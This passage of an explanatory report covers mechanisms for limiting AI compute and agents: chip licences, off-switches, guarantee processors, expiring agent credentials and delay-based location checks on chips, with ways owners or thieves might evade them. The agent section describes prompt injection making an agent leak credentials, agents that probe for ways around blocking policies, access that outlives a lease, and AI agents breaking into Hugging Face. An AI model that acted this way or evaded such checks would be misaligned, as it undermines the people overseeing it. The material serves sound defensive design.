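or 0.5 per cent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because smartcards and payment terminals need a good deal of extra circuitry to resist power analysis and deliberately induced faults. But even blocks four times as large would use only 2 per cent of the chip. Petrie himself is more concerned that thousands of additional circuits would complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate customers from using it.

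The messages may be a bigger burden than the circuits. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The issuer would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. That would require an automated service, whereas the firmware design could use email. Petrie also estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request. At 16 bytes a nonce, that is enough for a little over 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Operators of air-gapped data centres might object to letting out any file of random-looking numbers, because someone could use it to smuggle out data.

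Petrie would include several kinds of block on each chip, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Some would have no random number generator and would build each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licences it has used. Others would rely on a key shared with the issuer, in case quantum computers make it possible to forge public-key signatures.

Another kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy. To renew the lease, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the issuer replies with the bits at those positions. Petrie expects about 100 renewals in five years, after which an owner who has kept every reply knows at most half of the secret. A typical new request then includes 25 bits the owner doesn't know. Guessing them takes roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

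That estimate is too generous if the block picks new positions after each wrong guess. The owner then gets each bit right with probability ¾, since he knows half the bits and guesses half the rest correctly. His chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so at one attempt per second he would need about three weeks. He would have to do this for every such block, though he could work on them all at once.

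### A guarantee processor

A manufacturer could also build a single lock and protect it heavily. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a design, called FlexHEG. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects it. If sensors detect an intrusion, they trigger the erasure of its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

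*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo from the same month as the interim report, sets two requirements for such a device. Nobody should be able to bypass it without disabling the chip, and the authorities should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. The second requirement makes the guarantees "flexible", since a government could install chips under one set of rules and later agree on stricter ones.

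A guarantee processor could enforce a lease, among other rules. It would hold a time-limited operating licence and shut down the chip if nobody renewed the licence. Because it monitors the chip's work, it could also enforce conditions on that work. It could count the arithmetic operations in a training run, without counting any twice, and keep hashes of the training data. A regulator could then license a particular training run up to a certain size. Petrie's firmware licence only lets the regulator decide whether the chip runs.

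The design is less complete than the off-switch. Checking all of a chip's traffic may slow the chip down, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of the slowdown. The survey also reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and the range of rules. They think a high standard of physical protection could take several years. They recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source designs, so that outsiders can examine the part everyone has to trust.

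### Comparing the three designs

| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Update to existing chips; Petrie estimated within a year | New generation of chips | New hardware; strong physical protection could take several years |
| What the issuer controls | Whether a chip runs, and for how many clock cycles | Whether a chip runs, and for how many operations | Also the size of a training run, its data and the conditions of deployment |
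| What an attacker must defeat | One chain of firmware, memory and meter | Most of thousands of blocks | One guarantee processor in its enclosure |

The firmware licence is the only one of the three that could be used on existing chips, but it is also the easiest to attack. Petrie hoped to introduce it first and move to stronger hardware later, keeping the same licence format and approval process. The approval process could carry over to his embedded off-switches, since the regulator would still have to decide which customers may run chips. But the format would have to change, because the firmware licence names a device, while the later design needs a separate signed reply for each block's nonce. A regulator that switched designs would therefore have to rebuild its issuing service.

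Using thousands of blocks reduces the dependence on any single circuit, but the blocks can still share weaknesses. If they all have the same design, they share any logical error in it, which is why Petrie wants several kinds. They may also accept licences signed with the same key, and a thief who obtained that key could license any chip. FlexHEG concentrates the risk in one processor, but a manufacturer can afford to spend more on protecting one enclosure than on protecting each of 10,000 circuits.

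For domestic rules that companies are willing to follow, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours adapting the performance counters already on chips. RAND found such counters on the H100, where they track arithmetic operations and memory use, among other things. They are cheap to adapt but weak against a hostile owner, because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. For treaties between states that distrust each other, the survey favours enclosed guarantee processors.

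### Allowances without dates

Petrie's two licences each allow a limited amount of work and have no expiry date, so how long they last in calendar time depends on how the owner uses the chip. If the owner halves the clock speed, the example licence for the firmware design lasts nearly twelve days instead of six, but the chip completes the same number of cycles. An unused licence is still valid after a year if the owner has not installed a later one on that chip.

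The embedded off-switches count operations instead of cycles, so a chip that is on but idle uses none of its allowance. A six-day allowance could last about 600 days in a block that is busy 1 per cent of the time. Petrie writes of "daily" licences and of a validity period of days. Since the blocks contain no calendar, this must mean an allowance that a busy chip would use up in about that time.

Counting work avoids the slow-clock problem of Gray and Cheriton's leases. An owner who slows the clock of a chip with a firmware licence also slows its computation, so they gain nothing. The meter still has to be accurate, but the chip doesn't need a trustworthy source of time.

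An issuer who stops renewing such a licence knows how much more the chips can compute, but not when they will stop. Suppose a regulator allows each of 10,000 chips only one licence of 10¹⁵ cycles at a time. After the last renewal, the chips can run for at most 10¹⁹ cycles in total, whether the owner uses them up in a week or over several years. This is a useful limit on training a large model, because training takes so much computation. It does much less to stop someone from running a dangerous model that already exists, because the allowance could last a long time at a few queries a day.

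With the off-switches, each block counts only its own operations, and a block that routes data may be far busier than one that adds numbers. When the busiest block uses up its allowance, the chip starts to produce errors, even though other blocks have plenty left. The issuer would have to set a different allowance for each kind of block, or give every block enough for the busiest.

FlexHEG's operating licences have a time limit, so the guarantee processor would need a clock that the owner can't turn back, in addition to any meter for the chip's work.

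### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-grade scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers technically plausible mechanisms with no working prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas without a clear way to build them.

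The survey rates all the mechanisms that would enforce a lease in hardware as "requires R&D", including embedded off-switches, remote disablement, hardware-enforced licences, metering on the chip and FlexHEG's verifiable records. It does not rate Petrie's firmware licence separately. The closest mechanism it rates is remote attestation linked to a cryptographic licence, which is near-term if it builds on the protected hardware already in commercial chips, but requires R&D if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Remote disablement gets a second, worse rating of "speculative" for political feasibility, because many countries would not accept a foreign power being able to turn off their chips.

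These ratings come from a review of published work, not hardware tests. The survey took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and it could not include chip makers' unpublished work. Even so, its judgement is hard to reconcile with Petrie's hope in 2024 of deployment within a year. The technical tasks he listed may well be as small as he thought, but a manufacturer has to carry them out, and he had to work from public documents.

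Stronger hardware takes longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, mostly to protect the chips against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites CNAS's estimate that it would take a further 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. If firms had begun in April 2026, protected chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, anyone could avoid a licence by using older chips.

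### NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA already leases GPU functions to commercial customers, usually for a day at a time. Its vGPU software lets virtual machines use a data centre's GPUs, for example to give office staff a remote desktop with good graphics. NVIDIA uses these leases to charge for the software, so they are a precedent for renewing leases routinely but not for resisting an attacker. The first version of NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing User Guide* (2016) dates from September 2015, and in August 2016 NVIDIA added instructions for setting how long a machine may borrow a licence.

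When a virtual machine starts, it requests a licence from a licence server, which issues one from a pool the customer has bought. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives a default term of one day, and administrators can choose anything from 10 minutes to a week. The machine can work without contacting the server during the term, but must obtain a new licence when it ends. If it can't get a licence, it keeps trying. In a sample log from a network failure, it tried every 12 to 18 seconds until the server came back.

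A machine without a licence starts at full capability and loses it in stages, according to a version 16 edition of NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows down programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, which most AI software depends on. After 24 hours, the limit drops to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working. Full capability returns when the machine obtains a licence, although users may have to restart some programs.

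This schedule counts from when the machine started, so it mainly describes a machine that has never had a licence. If a licence runs out while the machine is working, the guide specifies a warning and requires a new licence. An AI lease would need a more exact rule, because the issuer has to know how long a model can keep running after the last renewal.

The vGPU licence also differs from Petrie's in ways that suit a paying customer more than a hostile one. A chip with embedded off-switches can do nothing until its first licence arrives, whereas a virtual machine can run at full performance for 20 minutes without one. Restarting the machine should give it another 20 minutes, since the count begins at startup. The customer's administrator sets the licence's term on the customer's own machine. NVIDIA's driver enforces the restrictions, but some uses are covered only by the licence agreement,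 with no technical enforcement. In those cases the status command reports that the product is licensed even though the machine never requested a licence.

The licence runs on calendar time, so it again depends on an accurate clock. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice, a machine may fail to get a licence if someone sets its clock back by a large amount.

A virtual machine that shuts down properly returns its licence to the pool, but if it crashes, the server has to wait for the licence's term to end. Gray and Cheriton's file server had a similar problem with lost workstations. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software v19.0 through 19.3* (2025) warns that test systems which create and discard many machines can run out of licences as a result. It gives the wait as seven days, although the licensing guide's default term is one day. NVIDIA suggests a shorter term.

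## Giving an AI agent credentials that expire

An issuer can stop an AI agent by letting a chip's licence run out, but this also stops everything else on the chip. A credential lease limits only the agent's access to particular tools and services.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program that works in a loop. The program sends a language model the task and the results so far, the model's output selects the next tool, and the program calls that tool. The program holds the credentials, and the paper forbids giving the model access to them. Otherwise an attacker could plant instructions in a document the model reads (*prompt injection*) and get the model to reveal a password.

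The credential check is easier to protect than the checks in the schemes for weights and chips, which run in the holder's own building. The service that receives an agent's call checks the credential on its own machines and by its own clock, so the agent's operator gains nothing by slowing the clock or opening up the processor on their machines. However, the lease covers only services that check credentials, so an agent whose lease has ended can still read public websites, for example.

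### How a broker issues a credential

A company might use an agent to install a new version of its online shop on its servers. The simplest way to authorize the agent is to give it a permanent API key, a secret string that the servers accept as proof of permission. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because API keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them.

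The company could instead use a *broker*, a service that issues a credential for one job. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, sets out a procedure for this on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. For the online shop, it would work as follows:

1. An *orchestrator*, the program that hands out tasks, starts the agent. The agent gets a private key and a unique identity, which records the orchestrator, the task and this particular run.
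2. The orchestrator asks the broker for the access the task needs, such as permission to install version 4.2 of the shop on the company's servers.
3. The broker compares the request with a *permission ceiling*, the most that the application may ever grant. If the request is within the ceiling, the broker issues a token, a signed file that states what the agent may do and until when. The default term is 5 minutes, and the token works only with the agent's private key.
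4. If the task takes longer, the agent renews the token before it expires. The new token can carry the same permissions or fewer, but never more. The broker logs each renewal and stops at a set number.
5. When the last token expires, the servers refuse the agent's calls. No later agent receives the same identity.

Before step 3, the broker must verify the agent's identity. Artis uses SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying programs. A SPIFFE server can check information from the platform a program runs on before giving the program an identity. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that riskier deployments require more evidence, such as attestation from a TEE. Their approach repeats the check at each renewal, and the result can affect how long the next credential lasts.

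Artis argues that nobody can choose an agent's permissions before it runs, because an agent given the same task twice may do it differently. Issuing the token when the task starts only partly solves this, since the orchestrator still has to predict what the agent will need. Too few permissions leave the agent stuck, and too many give it the broad access that the broker was supposed to prevent. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions, but they leave the method out of their specification.

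HashiCorp has built a small example with Vault, its system for leasing secrets. Employees ask questions about a database in plain language, and each chat session gets its own database credential, which expires in 5 minutes. The log links every request and renewal to a session. If the sessions shared an account, the log would show only that some part of the application had read the data. HashiCorp calls the example a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

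A token should also end when its task does. Artis gives the example of 100 agents that each finish a task in 2 minutes but hold a 15-minute token, so a stolen token would still work for 13 minutes after the task ends. At the example's 1,000 rounds a day, this adds up to 21,666 hours of unneeded access. But only 720 two-minute rounds fit in a day, so the total should be 15,600 hours. With Artis's default of 5 minutes, it would still be 3,600 hours, so the broker should cancel each token as soon as the agent reports that it has finished.

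### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) explains that a *bearer token* works for anyone who has it. A *key-bound token* works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key.

Suppose the deployment agent accidentally writes its token to a log file, and an attacker reads the log a minute later. If it is a bearer token, a short term gives little protection, because a script can start installing a hostile version of the shop within seconds. If the token is key-bound, the servers reject the attacker's call because the attacker doesn't have the key.

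*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to tie a token to the agent that requested it. When the agent requests a token, it signs the request with its private key, and the issuer ties the token to the matching public key. For each later call, the agent signs a new proof containing the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service accepts the call only if the proof matches the token's key.

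An attacker might steal a proof along with the token. Services therefore accept a proof for only a few seconds or minutes, and can reject any proof whose unique number they have seen before. DPoP doesn't sign the contents of a request, so an attacker who intercepted one could change which version of the shop the servers install. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this.

The agent's own operator may also cheat. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who uses a bank computer to sign proofs dated in the future, then copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's controls. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce that the employee could not have predicted. The nonce doesn't help if an attacker's code runs inside the agent's program. Even if the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, that code can sign new proofs with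 it as long as the agent is online.

### A 40-minute task on 15-minute tokens

Suppose the broker issues 15-minute tokens and installing the shop takes 40 minutes. Three tokens used one after another would last 45 minutes, so the agent needs at least two renewals. It should renew early in case the broker is slow to reply. If it renews 2 minutes before each token expires, at minutes 13 and 26, the last token expires at minute 41, one minute after the installation finishes.

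fnox's *Credential leases*, the guide to a tool that gives developers temporary credentials in place of permanent ones, describes a longer margin of 5 minutes. With that margin, the agent renews at minutes 10, 20 and 30. If the broker allows only two renewals, the agent loses access at minute 35, when some servers have the new version of the shop and others still have the old one. It would be safer for the broker to limit the total time, for instance to 60 minutes, so that the agent can renew early without using up its allowance.

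A thief who strikes at minute 5 would gain the following, assuming the 60-minute limit:

| What the thief obtains | How long it is useful |
|---|---|
| A permanent API key | Until someone cancels it |
| A bearer token that only the real agent can renew | 10 minutes |
| A bearer token that the broker renews for anyone who presents it | 55 minutes |
| A key-bound token without the key | Not at all |
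| Control of the agent's program, including use of its key | Up to 55 minutes |

Short expiry times lose most of their benefit if a broker renews bearer tokens for anyone who presents them. The broker should require proof that the requester holds the key for renewal as well as for use. If a thief controls the agent's program, a limit on total time across renewals helps more than either a short expiry time or the key. A thief who can use a bearer token for only 10 minutes may still do serious damage, because that is long enough to start an installation.

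OpenAI reported that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 used credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed. Those credentials had presumably not expired.

### Standards for delegation

Most current proposals build on OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask whether an application may access your account. The user approves the agent's request in a browser, and an *authorisation server* issues the agent an access token, so the agent never learns the user's password. The token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for, which lets a service check the permissions of both. An agent that acts on its own behalf can get a token without a user's approval.

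OAuth is widely used, but most of the rules for agents are still drafts. One draft, by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines OAuth with *workload identity*, which gives each running program its own identity, as SPIFFE does. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with the group's own version.

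OAuth has no single standard way to record that one party is acting with another's permission, according to *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF. If the deployment agent starts a second agent to test the shop, the servers need to identify who authorised the second agent, but systems from different suppliers may record this differently or not at all.

Standards work on access between organisations is further along. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reports that the IETF's steering group approved a method called identity chaining in the summer. If an agent needs to call a partner company's service, its own authorisation server gives it a short-lived signed grant addressed to that partner. The partner's server checks the grant and issues its own token, so each company keeps control of access to its services.

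One call from an agent may pass through many of an organisation's internal services, and any of them could leak the agent's token. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the first service exchange the agent's token for one that covers only the current transaction. In the paper's example, the new token fixes the details of an order for 100 Microsoft shares and lasts 6 minutes. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes that these tokens also carry information about the agents involved. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, has a group working on how users delegate actions to agents.

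Ordinary practice is well behind these drafts. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth, told the US standards agency in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) that most deployments relied on makeshift measures such as manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials. The response followed the foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025).

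### Harm within a valid term

An agent can do damage even with a valid token and correct permissions. It may misunderstand the task, or an attacker may redirect it with prompt injection. In the second case, the agent is a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Binding the token to a key prevents neither problem, because the real agent makes the call.

A better defence is to check what each call would do. OAuth permissions are usually *scopes*, broad categories such as "manage deployments". Olivier, co-chair of the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, points out that scopes cannot be used to decide whether this agent, acting for this user, may use this tool with these arguments. In one of the group's drafts, a gateway checks this with a policy service before the tool runs. The policy could then allow the agent to deploy version 4.2 of the shop and nothing else.

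Some actions also need a person's approval. DeCock describes an early proposal to the IETF in which an agent tries to send a $5,000 wire transfer. The bank's system refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer, which the agent can pass on but cannot change. The authorisation server then asks the right person for approval and issues a token for that transfer alone. Because the bank writes the description, the agent cannot get approval for one transfer and then make another. Under a similar rule from Kasselman and colleagues, a user's click in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation.

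According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), the AuthZEN group is also drafting a standard way for a policy service to tell an agent that an action needs approval first. The agent can wait or do other work until a manager decides, and the service then checks the policy again. Nick Davis of Okta, which supports the work, says that when a policy blocks agents today, they try increasingly complex ways around it.

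These checks depend on rules that someone has to write. A policy can confirm that the agent is installing version 4.2 but not that version 4.2 is free of harmful code. If the bank requires approval only for transfers of $5,000 or more, an agent could send many transfers of $4,900 without approval unless the policy adds them up. A manager who receives hundreds of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

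If someone notices the harm before the token expires, the issuer needs to revoke the token. A standard called CAEP lets services notify each other of events such as a withdrawn session, and Kasselman and colleagues require a service that receives such a notice to stop accepting the affected tokens. DeCock reports that the OpenID Foundation members' vote on a profile to help different companies' CAEP systems work together is due to end on 10 October 2026. However, the issuer can't always revoke a credential. Of the 12 types in fnox's guide, five can only expire, including temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud, which can last up to 12 hours.

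### Renewal without end

If a broker automatically renews an agent's 15-minute token for a year, the agent never loses access during that year. A thief still gets less from a single stolen token than from a permanent key, but the company has stopped deciding whether the agent should have access.

Artis's limit on the number of renewals addresses this, and the security check that Kasselman and colleagues attach to each renewal lets the broker refuse one before the limit is reached. But the check mostly covers the state of the agent and its machine, so an agent running approved software on a healthy machine could pass it long after anyone needed its work. The broker should therefore also check with the orchestrator that the task is still open.

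An orchestrator can get around a limit on renewals by starting a new agent for the same task. In Artis's procedure, the new agent has a new identity, so it gets a full set of renewals unless the broker counts them by task.

The credential used to obtain leases can also be permanent. fnox needs an existing login or key to request temporary credentials, and anyone who steals that login or key can keep requesting more. fnox can optionally protect the original credential with a hardware key that a person must touch each time the tool creates a lease. With one-hour leases, someone would have to be present about once an hour. This is a strong safeguard for a developer at a desk, but it defeats the purpose of leaving an agent to work unattended overnight.

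### Access that outlives the lease

Any account, key or scheduled job that the deployment agent creates during its 40 minutes can outlast its token. The longest-lived credential in fnox's guide is a key for adding machines to a private network, which can last 90 days. If the agent had permission to create one, the key could keep working for about three months after the task ended.

Even the standards allow some access to continue after a lease ends. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid exchanging an expired token for a transaction token, but they let the new token outlast the old one if the issuer's policy permits it, and they advise the issuer to weigh the risk. If a service exchanged the agent's token 1 second before it expired, and the new one lasted 6 minutes as in their example, the transaction could continue for almost 6 minutes after the agent's lease had ended. A stricter issuer could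 give every derived token the same expiry time as the original.

When one agent starts another, Artis requires a signed record of the delegation, and permissions can only become narrower with each delegation. The broker can then revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task or a whole chain of delegation. Artis states that revocation takes effect in under 30 seconds but reports no test of this.

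The broker can cancel only the credentials it has a record of. If the agent uses its valid access to create an ordinary password on a server, that password won't be in the broker's records. The safest course is to deny agents permission to create accounts, keys or scheduled jobs. When a task requires one, as installing software sometimes does, the company can give it its own expiry date and compare the server's accounts and jobs before and after the task. That comparison will miss anything the agent created on a system the company doesn't control.

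### Actions already taken

Ending a lease does not undo what the agent has already done, so the company has to prepare for damage before granting one. For example, it can keep a backup of the customer database that the agent's token cannot access, and keep the old version of the shop software ready to reinstall. It can also have the agent update a few servers first, and issue the token for the rest only once those are working.

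Kasselman and colleagues require logs that reveal tampering and record each authorisation decision, so that an investigator can reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. These records help the company find what it has to repair. A data leak can't be repaired, so an agent that can send data outside the company needs tighter limits on each call, however short its lease is.

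## Restricting a lease to a location

An issuer can also refuse to renew a lease because the chip has moved. This is mainly useful for export controls, where a government allows a sale to one country and wants the chip to stay there. Servers containing NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*).

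Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, attackers can fake GPS signals, and the real signals often can't get through data centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours *delay-based location verification*, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to calculate the farthest away it could be.

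### How delay limits distance

A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its device key, a private key stored inside it, and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance to the chip, *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The time is halved because the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away.

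Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km if the whole route ran through ordinary fibre. But a smuggler could send part of the traffic by radio, which travels at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious issuer would use 1,500 km.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit. The issuer can subtract the signing time only if it knows the chip's minimum signing time.

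Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away and the Chinese mainland is farther, so a reply within 12 ms, which limits the distance to 1,800 km, would rule out both. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would take at least 25 ms. The test is much harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark server there would have to receive the reply in less than 1 ms, including the time to sign, to rule out China.

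### Combining three servers

Each server's limit defines a circle on the map that must contain the chip. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, which can be a much smaller area.

If three servers sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1,000 km, a chip at the centre is 577 km from each. With straight cables and almost instant signing, each reply would take about 6 ms. Light in fibre can travel about 600 km each way in that time, so the chip must be within 600 km of each server. The three 600 km circles around the servers all overlap only in a small patch, which extends at most 43 km from the centre.

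The patch grows quickly if the replies are slower or the issuer allows for faster signals:

| Round trip to each server | Signal speed assumed | Limit from each server | Farthest the chip could be from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | Fibre | 600 km | 43 km |
| 6 ms | Vacuum | 900 km | 460 km |
| 10 ms | Fibre | 1,000 km | 577 km |
| 10 ms | Vacuum | 1,500 km | 1,130 km |

Cables take detours, so an issuer would do better to put a server close to each large data centre than to rely on several distant ones. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, the article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months.

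### Why an owner cannot fake a shorter distance

The owner of a chip in Shanghai can delay its replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away. He can't prepare a reply in advance, because he doesn't know the nonce. Putting an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the challenges doesn't help either, because that computer would have to forward each one to Shanghai and wait for the chip's signature, so the reply would still take at least 25 ms.

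A busy network or an indirect cable route can also make an honest owner look too far away. *AI compute governance*, a post that tried out the method in a few exercises, identified frequent false positives as a potential problem. One remedy is to repeat the test with new nonces and keep only the fastest reply. One fast reply is enough, because nothing can make a reply arrive too early. Repeating the test gets around brief congestion, but not a cable route that is always indirect.

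All of this depends on the device key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the challenges itself while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of the GPUs in small-scale tests.

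The device key is also a drawback for a chip licence, because it puts a secret worth stealing on a chip that would otherwise need only the issuer's public key.

### Silent chips and remote users

The test works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the test offers limited visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. This gap is serious because much of the smuggling happens at those stages. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs, which might never respond to a challenge.

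A missing reply also doesn't show why a chip is silent. The chip could be broken, switched off, in a truck, behind a failed network link or smuggled to Shanghai. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and about 300 of them are silent on a normal day. A smuggler could remove 50 without making the total look unusual, although the same 50 would stay silent day after day. IAPS suggests using delay tests to find anomalies, then following up with video or on-site inspections. It warns that video is easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated footage.

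A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes Chinese firms that rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. A chip in Malaysia that was training a Chinese company's model would still send a prompt, genuine reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, and so pass the check. To refuse renewal because of who was using the chip, the issuer would need evidence about the data centre's customers. The US Commerce Department introduced a rule on remote access in November 2026, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over such rentals.

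### Making renewal depend on the test

A location test only produces information, which someone then has to act on. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* treats verifying a chip's location and enforcing a rule about it as separate functions, and lists offline licensing among the ways to enforce such a rule. In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, proposed pairing circuits that prove a chip's location with time-limited licences.

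A combined scheme could work as follows:

1. The data centre asks the issuer to renew the lease on a particular chip.
2. A landmark server near the chip's declared site sends it several challenges.
3. The server signs a record of the chip's identity and its fastest reply, and sends this to the issuer.
4. If the reply was fast enough to rule out every prohibited place, the issuer signs a lease for that chip.
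5. If not, the issuer signs nothing, and the chip stops when its current allowance runs out.

The lease must name the chip that answered, or one chip in Malaysia could collect renewals for a hundred in Shanghai.

The issuer no longer needs to know why a chip doesn't respond. A chip that doesn't respond gets no new lease, so if it has been smuggled, it soon becomes useless. If a chip needs a lease before it can start, it is useless to the smuggler from the beginning, even if it went straight from a warehouse to China and no server ever located it.

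The test shows where the chip was at renewal, but the owner could move it afterwards. How much this matters depends on the licence design. A chip with Petrie's embedded off-switches would arrive without a lease unless the smuggler kept it powered throughout the journey. A chip with his firmware licensing could still use a licence that the owner had saved. The issuer should therefore send each licence shortly before the chip needs it.

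Failing closed can shut down honest owners' chips. If an undersea cable breaks and traffic takes a longer route, replies from a whole data centre may become too slow to pass the location check, and its chips would stop one by one as their leases ran out. The issuer could extend the leases by one term while an inspector visited, but it would need to limit how often it did so, because a smuggler could also claim that a cable had broken.

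The test doesn't work for air-gapped data centres because it needs a live connection. The issuer would have to send inspectors to those sites or exclude them from the scheme.

### Demonstrations on the H100

A small team of data centre security experts has demonstrated a location test on NVIDIA's H100 using only off-the-shelf software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The team said that generalist software engineers had built the prototype in a few weeks. According to Transformer, the prototype used servers from Google's cloud. This suggests that an issuer could rent existing computers as landmarks instead of installing new ones.

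The demonstration shows that the measurement works on a chip whose owner cooperates. It is little evidence of how well the device key would resist attack by an owner who had the chip in their own laboratory. The demonstration also did not include a lease, so a failed test would not have stopped the chip.

Estimates of how long a full system would take to build vary widely. Critics quoted by Transformer say that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Petrie replies that NVIDIA's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors, and IAPS estimates that the work could take as little as six months. These estimates differ partly because they cover different work. A software update for chips that already have a key may well take months, while better protection for that key would need new hardware.

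### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its own location software in December 2025. TRT World reported that customers could choose to install it and it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by NVIDIA. NVIDIA made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU Fleet Intelligence platform* (2026).

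The product is mainly a monitoring service. NVIDIA describes a program that runs on each server and reports temperatures, power use, faults and firmware state. Once a day or on request, the service checks signed evidence that each GPU is genuine and untampered. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100 and H200. According to NVIDIA's launch post, the service groups machines by the site where the customer enrolled them. The post describes no timing test, so outsiders can't judge from it how hard the location would be to fake.

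On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the software mandatory for *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a small number for a company of NVIDIA's size, as NVIDIA says its own fleet has hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

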